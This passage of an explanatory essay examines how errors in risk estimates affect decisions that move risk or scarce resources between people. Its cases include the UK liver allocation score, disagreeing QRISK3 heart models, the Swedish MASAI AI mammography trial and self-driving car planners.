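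A shortage of livers probably explains part of this. Only 60% of recent patients had a transplant within a year, compared with 67% before the score. Keeping deaths slightly below their old level with fewer transplants is arguably a good result. It is unclear how much the score contributed, because the United Kingdom began sharing these livers nationally on the same day, and comparing the years before and after cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing helped very ill patients in areas that had been short of livers.

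Moving livers to older patients does not seem to have made transplants less successful. The monitoring report found no significant change in survival at 90 days or one year. But the comparison year included only 579 of the relevant transplants from brain-dead donors, so the report could easily have missed a change of a percentage point or two. One-year survival also doesn't measure how many decades recipients will live, and critics of the five-year limit are worried about the loss of those decades.

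The service has corrected the score more than once. In September 2019 it removed a software fault after eight days, when an untested change had altered which patients appeared in the rankings. On 4 October 2022 it re-estimated the weights and the reference survival curves, a revision that Narayanan and colleagues link to the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it set the weight for being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer, although that factor had been statistically significant. Neither revision changed the five-year limit.

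### The 2025 review

In March 2025, British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute to an official review of whether to keep the system. The reviewers had draft recommendations by September. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft, they proposed ranking patients by need, using quality of life and other clinical factors as well as UKELD. They also recommended that the calculation no longer use unadjusted age, and called for an appeals process and a tool for people to calculate their own scores.

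The old score was still in use in 2026. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 lists age among its factors. Mehew and colleagues, two of them statisticians at the transplant service, described the score in the present tense in July 2026. PSC Support complained that the service had still not made some previously agreed changes after more than five years.

Ranking by need would avoid the subtraction and its errors, and it would lose little, because predicted survival in the five years after a transplant varies so little between patients. Removing age from the score is riskier. If older patients die sooner from equally severe disease, a score that ignores age will underestimate their danger, as SOFA did, and deaths on the list may rise. Younger patients would gain less than some of them hope, because they would rank level with equally ill older patients and the decades they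 stood to gain would still not count.

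## Heart disease scores that disagree about the same patient

British doctors currently use a score called QRISK3 to predict heart attacks and strokes. Researchers fitted it to the records of nearly 8 million patients, yet models built from records like these can give the same patient very different risks. Too little data could explain many of the errors in crash research, where a curve may be based on 202 pedestrians or 37 laboratory tests, but it doesn't explain this disagreement.

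### From a medical record to a percentage

QRISK3 estimates the chance that a person with no history of heart disease or stroke will develop either within ten years. Like the liver score, it uses Cox regression, which raises a reference patient's chance of staying well to a power that depends on the actual patient's characteristics. If the reference patient has a 97% chance of staying well and the actual patient's exponent is 3.5, the actual patient's risk is $1-0.97^{3.5}$, or 10.1%. QRISK3 has separate equations for women and men, each using about 20 characteristics such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes, ethnicity and local deprivation. When the record lacks a cholesterol or blood pressure reading, the calculator fills in the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

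National guidelines in England make patients eligible for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, if their estimated risk of heart disease is 10% or more. A patient at 9.9% does not qualify, although the guidelines also call the scores approximate and tell doctors to use their own judgement.

### Nineteen models and the same patients

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 ways of making this prediction on the records of 3.66 million patients at 391 English general practices. Seven were statistical models, including QRISK3 and the older Framingham score. The other 12 were types of machine-learning model, such as neural networks and random forests (which average many decision trees). All except Framingham used the same facts about each patient. The researchers fitted the new models on three-quarters of the patients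 and compared all the predictions on the rest.

The models ranked patients about equally well, with C statistics (the equivalent of the AUC for this kind of data) of around 0.87. But their risk estimates for individual patients differed. For patients with a QRISK3 risk close to 10%, one neural network gave risks from 2.4% to 7.2%, and one random forest from 2.9% to 9.2%. Of the 223,815 patients above 7.5% on QRISK3, 57.8% fell below that threshold when the researchers used another model. Of the 691,664 at or below it, 13.6% moved above it.

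Both ranges lie entirely below 9.5%, so the models' estimates were systematically lower than QRISK3's. Most patients left their practice, died of something else or reached the end of the study before ten years had passed, which statisticians call censoring. QRISK3 allows for this, but many of the models had a known fault, common in machine-learning programs, of counting such patients as having stayed well for the full ten years. Suppose 10 in every 100 patients would fall ill, spread evenly over the decade, but half of the 100 move away after five years. The records would contain only 7.5 cases, and a model that ignored the departures would underestimate everyone's risk.

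Li and colleagues found this error in their calibration plots, but it barely affects the usual summary figures. All the models had Brier scores of about 0.03, and underestimating a risk by 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the score. The C statistic depends only on the order of the predictions, so swapping two patients at 1% and 1.5% counts as much as swapping two at 10% and 20%. In a mostly healthy population, most comparisons involve people at low risk.

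The 57.8% is therefore too high an estimate of how much equally good models disagree, because many of the alternatives were worse than QRISK3. But correcting for censoring would not remove all of the disagreement. The neural network gave some patients three times the risk of others with the same QRISK3 score, and raising all its predictions by the same factor would leave that ratio unchanged. When the researchers left out the censored patients, the overall level of the predictions changed, but they varied as much as before.

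### Which choices move the number

In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) used one type of model throughout but varied its inputs. They started with the factors in QRISK2, the version then in use, and added more in stages, using the records of 3.86 million English patients. The table shows how estimates changed for people whose risk was 9% to 10% under the first model. Each row adds to the model in the row above, and each range covers the middle 95% of these people's recalculated risks.

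| Added to the model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| The extra factors in QRISK3, such as migraine and steroid use | 8.0–13.5% | 8.4–11.8% |
| Alcohol abuse, anxiety, an enlarged heart chamber and heavy use of health care | 7.7–16.1% | 8.3–13.8% |
| Calendar year | 4.9–15.0% | 5.5–13.2% |
| Region of England | 4.6–15.5% | 5.1–13.7% |
| Missing readings estimated from the whole record instead of averages | 4.4–16.3% | 4.6–15.8% |

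The first model's 95% confidence interval for these women ran from 9.1% to 9.9% on average. The final range is about 15 times as wide. The interval is narrow because the model used millions of records and the interval covers only chance differences in which patients were sampled, not the choice of factors. The changes to the model also barely affected the C statistic for women, which rose from 0.86 to 0.87.

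Calendar year had the largest effect. Rates of heart disease and stroke fell by about 4% a year during the study period, 1998 to 2015, and the QRISK models did not account for this. After ten years of such a decline, the rate is about two-thirds of what it was ($0.96^{10}=0.66$), so a 10% risk at the start of the decade would be 6.6% at the end. Pate and colleagues estimated that the first model put 6.65 million people in England above the statin threshold in 2016, and that 3.8 million of them would fall below the threshold under the final model.

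Greater use of statins may have caused some of the decline, but rates also fell among people already taking them. Changes in how practices kept records may also have contributed. QRISK's developers refit it to newer data, which helps, but a model fitted to a long period still averages over the changes within it.

An error of this kind affects everyone assessed in the same year. It can put millions of people on the wrong side of the 10% threshold while hardly changing how they rank by risk. Leaving out a medical factor, however, shifts people's scores in different directions. Alcohol abuse multiplied a woman's rate of disease by 1.36, so a score that omits it is too low for a woman who abuses alcohol and slightly too high for everyone else.

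In the ovarian cancer study, Barreñada and colleagues also measured how often a model's recommendation for a patient, at a 10% threshold, differed from that of most other models. With 10,000 training patients, this happened in 1% of cases when the models differed only in their random samples, and in 11% when the modelling choices and the data source also varied.

### Unstable predictions from small samples

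Most medical models are built on data from far fewer patients than QRISK3, so their predictions depend much more on which patients happened to be sampled. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) describes each published model as one of many that the same team could have produced from other samples of the same size. Researchers can approximate the others by bootstrapping. They draw patients at random from the original data, allowing repeats, until they have a new sample of the same size. Then they refit the model, predict the same patient's risk again, and repeat the process many times.

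In their 2025 BMJ paper, Riley and colleagues built two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500 of those patients, of whom 35 had died. For one person, the model built from 500 patients estimated a 24% risk of death, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. The model built from 40,830 patients gave much narrower intervals. Predictions also tend to be less stable for people with unusual combinations of characteristics, because the data contain few others like them.

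Accounting for this uncertainty can change a decision. In another of their examples, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models is 4.7%, which is below his threshold. The difference matters little here, because someone with a 5% threshold should be nearly indifferent at either figure. An interval from 8% to 58% is a much stronger reason to look for more information.

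Riley and colleagues want developers to publish these intervals, but they don't think doctors should show them to every patient, because some would find them confusing or distressing. A member of a patient group similarly thought it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of the uncertainty, but accepted that some would not want the details. This member had once heard from a consultant that a patient had a 70% chance of survival, and later wondered how reliable the figure was and whether a range might have changed the treatment.

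### The reference class problem

When two models give a patient 6% and 10%, there may be no answer to which is closer to the patient's real risk. Philip Dawid explains why in *On Individual Risk*, where he asks how likely a man called Sam is to die in the next 12 months. We could count deaths among men of Sam's age, or among men of his age who smoke, or among those who smoke and exercise. Sam belongs to all of these groups, and each has its own death rate.

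Adding more facts about Sam may not solve the problem. The rates might stabilize as the description became more complete, but Dawid sees little evidence that they would, and such evidence would be hard to collect. Each added fact shrinks the group of people who match the description until only Sam is left, and the rate is then 0 or 1, depending on whether Sam dies. Even a coin toss might be predictable to someone who knew the position and speed of every molecule involved, and the probability of heads would then also be 0 or 1.

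Dawid then tries the opposite approach, in which a forecaster assigns a probability to every case and Dawid tests the forecasts against what happens. The forecasts must match the observed frequency in every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as all the Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters with the same information both pass every test, their forecasts will eventually become almost identical.

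That comes close to defining an individual risk, but with serious limits. The agreement holds only over an endless series of cases, so changing one person's forecast would never break it. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass. The result also depends on the information used. A forecaster who knows the wind speed as well as when it rained will give different probabilities from one who knows only when it rained, and both can be right given what they know.

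Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, though he would still use forecasts that had passed many tests. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, by Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein, leaves open whether they exist. Its mathematics works whether individual probabilities are real or each person's outcome is already determined.

For decisions about risk, it is usually more useful to ask which information the forecaster should have used. The heart patient's 10% and 6.8% are rates for similar people at the start and end of a decade, so a doctor treating someone at the end of it should prefer the 6.8%. Dawid agrees that we should use more detailed information when we have it, but he also sees a case for deliberately using only a few characteristics, perhaps ones set by law. Those forecasts would be less specific to the person but easier to check.

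### Making two models agree

Disagreement between two models is also evidence that at least one of them is wrong, as when two heart scores differ by more than 5 percentage points for many patients. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein base a procedure on this.

1. Collect the patients for whom X is more than 5 points higher than Y. Say they make up a tenth of the population, and that their average risk is 14% according to X and 6% according to Y.
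2. Find out how many of them fell ill, using data that neither model was fitted on. Say it was 8%.
3. Correct the model with the larger error. Here X is 6 points too high, so subtract 6 points from its prediction for everyone in this group.
4. Look for a new group on which the models disagree, in either direction, and repeat.

In this example the correction lowers X's average squared error by $0.1\times0.06^2$, or 0.00036. As with multicalibration, the process has to end because every correction lowers the error, and it ends only when few disagreements are left. The amount of data needed depends on how much agreement we want, not on how complicated the models are. Halving the share of patients the models still disagree about takes roughly eight times as many cases.

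Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tried the procedure on five public datasets on topics such as crime, income and credit, and the pairs of models became almost identical. They also showed that if only one model is accurate for a large enough minority group, the procedure preserves that accuracy. But close predictions can still lead to different decisions when they fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so Du and colleagues (2024) extended the procedure to make the models agree on decisions too.

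The guarantee requires both sides to agree on the data, and much of the disagreement among the heart models is about the data. If one model treats patients who left follow-up as healthy and another does not, the procedure cannot reconcile them until someone decides how to count those patients. It also cannot determine whether patients from 1998 belong in a test of predictions for 2016.

Agreement also does not guarantee truth. Roth and colleagues imagine a world in which it rains on half of all days, either by chance or because God chose the wet days in advance. Two forecasters who knew only the date and always said 50% would agree, even if a better forecaster could tell the wet days from the dry ones.

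Scores will also still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues call one such person Kasey, and suggest sending these cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is better for Kasey. The second suggestion works for a decision that affects only Kasey. If a system is choosing between Kasey and somebody else, resolving the doubt in favor of one of them disadvantages the other.

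### When a score is worse than no score

A score can be wrong about many individuals and still improve treatment overall. Net benefit measures whether it does. It counts the people treated who would otherwise have had the disease (true positives), then subtracts the people treated needlessly (false positives) at a discount set by the treatment threshold $t$:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{N}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

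Here $N$ is the number of patients. A threshold of 20% gives odds of 1 to 4, so one needed treatment offsets four needless ones. At 10%, it offsets nine. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero.

The calibration check described earlier compared QRISK2 with a version of the American Framingham score adapted for Britain. At a threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men and Framingham would select 206. Suppose that 87 of the 1,000 would develop the disease, including 30 of the men selected by QRISK2 and 40 of those selected by Framingham. The figures of 30 and 40 are invented.

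| Policy | Treated and would have fallen ill | Treated needlessly | Net benefit per 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QRISK2 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| Framingham | 40 | 166 | −1.5 |
| Treat everybody | 87 | 913 | −141 |

Following Framingham instead of QRISK2 means treating ten more men who need treatment, but also 86 more who do not, which cancels out 21.5 needed treatments. By this measure, treating nobody would be better than following Framingham. Its risk percentages are wrong, but its ranking of the men may not be. If it ranked them as well as QRISK2 did, correcting the percentages so that it selected 110 men could make it just as useful.

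In *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) worked out when this happens. They simulated scores with correct risks, distorted the risks without changing anyone's rank, and compared each score with treating everybody and treating nobody. Every distortion reduced net benefit. A score could become worse than treating nobody if it overestimated risk at a threshold above the overall rate of disease, and worse than treating everybody if it underestimated risk at a threshold below that rate. Scores that bunched everyone too close to the average were never worse than either treating everybody or treating nobody.

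The damage was smaller when a score ranked patients well and when the threshold was close to the overall rate. In a real British population, 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed the disease within ten years, and Framingham was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and above. An error of the same size would probably matter less at the present threshold of 10%.

Their own case study concerns men who have had chemotherapy for testicular cancer. Surgeons often remove the remaining lymph nodes, which is pointless if the tissue is harmless. A model fitted to 150 Norwegian patients, 52% of whom had only harmless tissue, did badly on 315 patients in Indiana, where the figure was 27%. It was worse than assuming that everyone's tissue was harmless at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than assuming that nobody's was at thresholds from 65% to 90%. After it was recalibrated to the Indiana patients, it was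 no longer worse than either assumption.

### Treating a patient and endangering someone else

Two models can have the same net benefit but lead to opposite advice for the same patient. Barreñada and colleagues accept this, and argue that a benefit across the population is enough to justify using a model. That argument is strong for statins because the score guides a patient's own treatment, so the person who may suffer side effects is also the person who may avoid a heart attack. Patients can weigh the possible side effects against the possible benefit, ask for another blood test or refuse the drug.

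Harming someone else is harder to justify, because that person gets none of the benefit and usually can't refuse. Net benefit doesn't show who gains and who loses, so a net benefit that justifies offering statins to a million people can't, by itself, justify endangering one person to protect another.

To shift risk from one person to another, an AI also has to compare their risks. Two women might have risks of 9.5% and 7.5% in the first model built by Pate and colleagues. In the final model, women with the first score range from 4.4% to 16.3%, and women with the second from 3.5% to 12.6%. If the two women's risks are independent and roughly normal on a log scale, there is about a 30% chance that the final model would rank them in the opposite order. The chance is lower if a doctor assesses both in the same year, because the error from the falling rate of disease then affects both scores.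 A doctor prescribing statins doesn't have to rank them, because both can have a statin if they want one and neither loses anything when the other is treated.

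## The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

Unlike statins, radiologists' time is scarce. In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, because one may notice a tumour that the other misses. In the MASAI trial, between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a system that used an AI score to decide who got a second reader. By counting the cancers in each group, they could measure the effect of reallocating second readings without first having to prove that the score was right about any individual woman.

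### Who kept a second reader

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software, Transpara 1.7, gave each woman's images a score from 1 to 10. Its makers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each score, so the score is a ranking and not a probability of cancer. A score of 10 means that the images look more suspicious than about nine in ten others.

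| Score | Risk band | Radiologists | What the software gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Low | One | The score |
| 8–9 | Intermediate | One | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | High | Two | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10H (top 1%, from 9.8) | Extra high | Two | The same, plus a warning flag |

Each mark circled part of the image and carried its own score from 1 to 98. Radiologists could see the overall score from the start, but could see the marks only after switching them on at the end of their reading. Their instructions were to recall every woman with a 10H for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women.

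The default was two readers. In the AI group, only 3,800 women (7.2%) scored 10 and so kept two readers, and another 368 had no score and should have had the usual double reading. The other 92% had one reader, although an unsure radiologist could still refer a case to a meeting of two colleagues. Readings fell 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248.

The usual two radiologists read the scans of women with a score of 10, but now also saw the AI's marks and warnings. The time saved on everyone else's scans could go to other work, which matters because Sweden is short of breast radiologists.

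### Testing that a policy is no worse

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear mammogram and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. If losing a second reader led radiologists to miss more tumours, some of those should have appeared later as interval cancers.

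MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so to pass, the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to lie below 1.20. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the full results, which the table combines with the earlier counts.

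| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The method passed narrowly, since the upper end of the confidence interval had to stay below 1.20. By the usual formula, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed it past that limit. If the two groups had had equal rates, the upper end would have been about 1.35 and the method would have failed.

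The 12% reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the difference at 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a confidence interval from 70 fewer to 28 more. A trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming a reduction this small.

The 20% margin is also a moral choice, and nobody can derive it from the data. At the Swedish rate, it means the researchers would have accepted up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women to save radiologists' time.

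The difference in cancers found at screening was significant (p = 0.031 for the shares in the table), but it should be interpreted carefully. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra tumours would probably not have surfaced within two years. If the AI group had found only 11 more cancers, the share of its cancers found at screening would have been 77% instead of 80.5%.

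Finding the others early could still save lives, since most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Some may be harmless tumours that would never have caused symptoms, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, puts the usual estimate of such overdiagnosis at up to 10% of cancers found by screening. The AI group and the other group each had three of the lowest-grade early tumours, which is mildly reassuring. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial did not set out to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

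### Were women with low scores worse off?

Women with scores from 1 to 7 had the most to lose. One radiologist read their images instead of two, with no marks on the images, and knew the software had rated the women low-risk. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms over low-scored images and less likely to miss cancers in high-scored ones. But if the software had missed a tumour, a low score could also have made the only reader less suspicious. Sánchez cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

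No published result compares women with low AI scores across the two groups. The nearest evidence breaks results down by age, breast density and type of tumour. Gommers and colleagues found that screening detected a higher share of cancers in the AI group across ages and levels of density. Dense tissue can hide a tumour. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that, in women with extremely dense breasts, screening detected 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without.

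The results by type of tumour are less uniform. For invasive cancers, AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) gives shares of 78.3% with AI and 70.9% without. For cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* gives 90.7% and 91.8%. Screening with AI also found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

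None of this settles the matter, because women of every age and breast density can have low scores. Norwegian data give a better idea of what was at stake. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran the same version of the software on 117,709 old examinations that two radiologists had read without it.

| Score | Share of examinations | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers | All cancers per 1,000 examinations |
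|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 68% | 32 | 61 | 1.2 |
| 8–9 | 22% | 63 | 49 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 642 | 90 | 61 |

Two radiologists found only 32 cancers in about 80,000 low-scored examinations, so even leaving those images unread would have missed only about 1 cancer per 2,500 examinations. Removing just one reader would miss far fewer. Larsen and colleagues looked at 58 cancers that this version of the AI had scored below 10 and a later version scored 10. In 40% of them, one of the two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious, so a single reader picked at random would have missed half of those, or a fifth of the 58. If the same fraction applies to the 32, using one reader would miss about 6 cancers among the low-scored women, or 1 per 13,000 examinations.

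That figure is rough, and it comes from Norwegian women aged 50 to 69 and radiologists who had not seen the scores. Knowing the score might make radiologists less careful and increase the loss. Still, the trial found about 1 extra cancer per 700 women overall, so the loss to low-scored women would have to be many times larger than this estimate to cancel that gain.

A second reader also can't find a cancer that isn't visible on the images. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) reviews 46 interval cancers, 19 of which had scores from 1 to 7. In 12 of those 19, radiologists who re-examined the earlier images knowing there had been a cancer found no sign of it. A more alert reader, or a second one, might have found the other seven.

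The trial itself may provide a direct answer. Kristina Lång, who leads it, told Allegretto that the team was running the software on the images from the double-reading group. Because the trial assigned women to groups at random, women whose images scored low should be similar in both groups, except in how radiologists read their images. Comparing them would show whether losing the second reader did any harm.

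### An outcome trial in place of calibration

An outcome trial doesn't require proof that a score is calibrated for every kind of person. Any mistakes in the score, and any mistakes radiologists make by trusting it, affect the number of cancers in the AI group. Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference to the policy, which was not possible with the before-and-after figures for the UK liver score.

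But the result, like net benefit, is a total. A fall of 21 interval cancers per 100,000 women could mean 21 fewer among women with a score of 10 and no change for anyone else. It could also mean 41 fewer among those women and 20 more among women with low scores, which would leave some women worse off.

The trial also tested two changes at once, since the AI group lost most of its second readings and gained the marks and scores, which may account for all of the improvement. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which two radiologists read every image with AI support. It found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in similar women screened earlier without AI, which is similar to the Swedish increase for the same age group. The comparison was not randomised, and the AI saved radiologists no work, but the result suggests that removing second readings may not have contributed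 to the Swedish increase. To isolate the effect of moving readers, a trial would have to compare the Swedish system with one that gives every woman AI support and two readers.

In the American WISDOM trial, 28,372 women had either annual mammograms or screening tailored to their estimated risk. According to Springer Medicine, so many women departed from the recommended schedule that the effectiveness of the tailored approach remained uncertain. MASAI avoided this problem because the change it tested took place after the woman had gone home and did not require her to do anything.

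### Rare groups and new software

Even with 106,000 women, MASAI had too few in some groups to estimate AI's effect on them. Screening found no cancers among the 113 women with a moderate inherited risk of breast cancer. Among the 2,173 who had already had breast cancer, screening found ten cancers with AI and eight without. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity.

Evidence from elsewhere gives some reason to worry about women whose breasts look unusual. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examines women with earlier breast surgery or metal clips left by a biopsy. Screening had missed 18 cancers in this group. The AI gave eight of those examinations a low score and marked the right place in only three, so it offered little protection where the radiologist had failed. These figures don't show how it does on all cancers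 in such women, because cancers that radiologists have missed are a hard test for any software.

The software also changes faster than trials can test it. Transpara 2.1 was available for clinical use from December 2024, more than a year before the full results for version 1.7 came out. In the Norwegian data, the new version did better on average, giving a score of 10 to 689 of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 642. But 11 cancers fell from 10 to a lower score, and under the Swedish rule those women would have lost their second reader because of the update. In three of the 11, both radiologists had rated the images at least moderately suspicious.

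Hospitals can also need different settings. When researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to reset the threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A trial result applies to a particular version and threshold, used by particular radiologists. In MASAI, 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening. Many Swedish regions have already begun using the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, so they will have to decide how much retesting each update needs.

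### Randomising cars

A company could randomly give half its cars a planner that shifts risk and the other half a planner that only brakes in lane, then compare injuries between the two groups, counting everyone on the road. This would test the planner without staging crashes and randomly choosing whom a car should hit, which would be unethical.

If the two planners were equally safe, such a trial would need about 940 serious injuries to have an 80% chance of passing a 20% non-inferiority margin. The fleet would have to drive more than 9 billion miles to reach that number, even at the highest rate Cruise estimated for collisions like the one in San Francisco, which was one every 10 million miles. Counting all injuries would be quicker, but ordinary crashes could then hide any effect of the rare choices about which of two people to put at risk.

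Consent is a further obstacle. The Swedish women received information about the trial with their invitations, and 172 declined to take part. Pedestrians and cyclists would not know which planner an approaching car was using, and they could not opt out.

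## When errors in the estimates defeat the case for moving risk

The eight cases differ in what they move and in whether anyone could check the results.

| Case | What moves | Estimate | Main error | Could it reverse the choice? | Outcomes checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian curves | The impact, from one pedestrian to another | Injury risk at a given speed | Leaves out age | Yes, for people of very different ages | Past crashes only |
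| Rib models | Crash load, from one occupant to another | Chance of two or more broken ribs | Too low for the frailest | Yes, between a robust and a frail person | Laboratory tests, seven real crashes |
| Munich planner | Collision risk, among road users | Collision probability × harm | Ignores frailty | Yes, if two paths score closely | Simulation only |
| Cruise | Danger, from other traffic to anyone under the car | Severity level, from the side of impact | Wrong side | It did | One crash, and only the course taken |
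| Ventilators | A ventilator | SOFA score | Wrong by age and, less so, by race | Yes, especially between young and old | Yes, in patient records |
| Livers | A donated liver | Days of life gained within five years | Cancer seemed to prolong life | Yes | Before and after, not randomised |
| Statins | Nothing moves between people | Ten-year risk of heart disease | Models disagree about one patient | Yes, near the 10% threshold | Yes, in patient records |
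| Breast screening | A second radiologist | AI ranking of the images | Unknown for low-scored women | Unknown for low-scored women | Randomised trial |

In every case except breast screening, the known error is large enough to reverse some choices. Most of these are choices between people with similar estimates, or between different kinds of people, such as a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old.

The cases also differ in how soon people can discover a mistake. A hospital makes the same kind of decision repeatedly and records who lives. Even so, the British transplant service used its liver score, with its error about cancer, for more than four years before re-estimating the weights. Engineers write a car's rule long before the car applies it in a fraction of a second, and every car in the fleet follows it, so the rule is as much a policy as the liver score. But Cruise had only five recorded collisions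 with pedestrians to learn from. A doctor who doubts a score can also order another test, which a car cannot do in an emergency.

### The argument for acting on the best estimate

An agent that only wants to minimize harm should act on its best estimate, even if the estimate is poor. This advice is usually based on expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

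In a well-known example from the philosopher Frank Jackson (1991), a doctor called Jill has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, and B and C each have an expected value of 0. Jill should prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the others would be better. By the same reasoning, a self-driving car makes the correct choice if it steers towards the person who, on good evidence, is less likely to be badly hurt, even if that person turns out to have brittle bones.

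The expected harm to a person is the average over everyone who looks the same to the system, so hidden differences among those people do not change the calculation. Take the earlier example in which everyone has a score of 20%, but half truly face 2% and half face 38%. If the system moves a 30% risk onto such people 100 times, about 20 people are hurt instead of 30, even though half of the moves were mistakes. If it could tell the two kinds of people apart, it would move the risk only onto those at 2%, and about 16 people would be hurt. Better data is worth looking for because it would prevent about four more injuries, but the system should still move the risk in the meantime because doing so already prevents about ten.

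Keeping to the default also relies on a guess, because a car that always brakes in its lane behaves as if steering never did less harm. That guess may be a very good one. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response to this problem, given how little the car can know and how tyres grip the road. A tyre has limited grip to share between turning and braking. If turning takes 60% of it, about 80% is left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles and combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle.

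If Davnall is right, an agent minimising expected harm would brake in emergencies and need no injury curve. But the argument does not extend to ordinary driving. A car overtaking a cyclist has to choose how much room to leave on each side, and Krügel and Uhl (2024) point out in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that braking does not settle that choice. Hospitals have no equivalent of braking, since any rule that gives a liver to one patient withholds it from another.

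### Errors that fall on one person or one group

The argument for acting holds only if the estimates are right on average for the people and choices they are used on. An error in only one person's estimate can break that condition. If a planner applied Monfort and Mueller's adult formula to a nine-year-old girl, it would rate her as safer to hit than any woman at the same speed. It would therefore steer towards the girl, and no evidence supports that choice. An ideal agent would know that the formula did not cover children and would not rely on it, but software uses whatever figure its engineers give it.

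Choosing the option with the lowest estimated harm tends to select an estimate that is too low, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. The estimates therefore need to be right in the cases where the system decides to shift risk, which is a stricter test than being right overall. Suppose the true difference in harm between two options varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the estimate of that difference has a standard error of 14.1. When the estimate favours shifting, the estimated reduction in harm averages 13.8 points, but the true reduction averages only 4.6. Shifting still reduces harm, but by only a third as much as estimated.

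Acting on an estimate that favors moving risk can increase harm if the default is usually the better option. Suppose that in past cases steering did 10 points more harm than braking on average, and that the best forecast gives one-third of the weight to the new estimate and two-thirds to past experience. If the new estimate is that steering would reduce harm by 10 points, the forecast is that it would increase harm by 3.3 points, so the car should stay in its lane.

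Errors about a group also affect the same people repeatedly. If a planner underestimates the danger to older cyclists by 5 points, it will rate an older cyclist as the person in less danger whenever the true risks are close. As a result, it will move risk onto older cyclists too often and away from them too rarely. A planner that ignores age does not single them out in this way.

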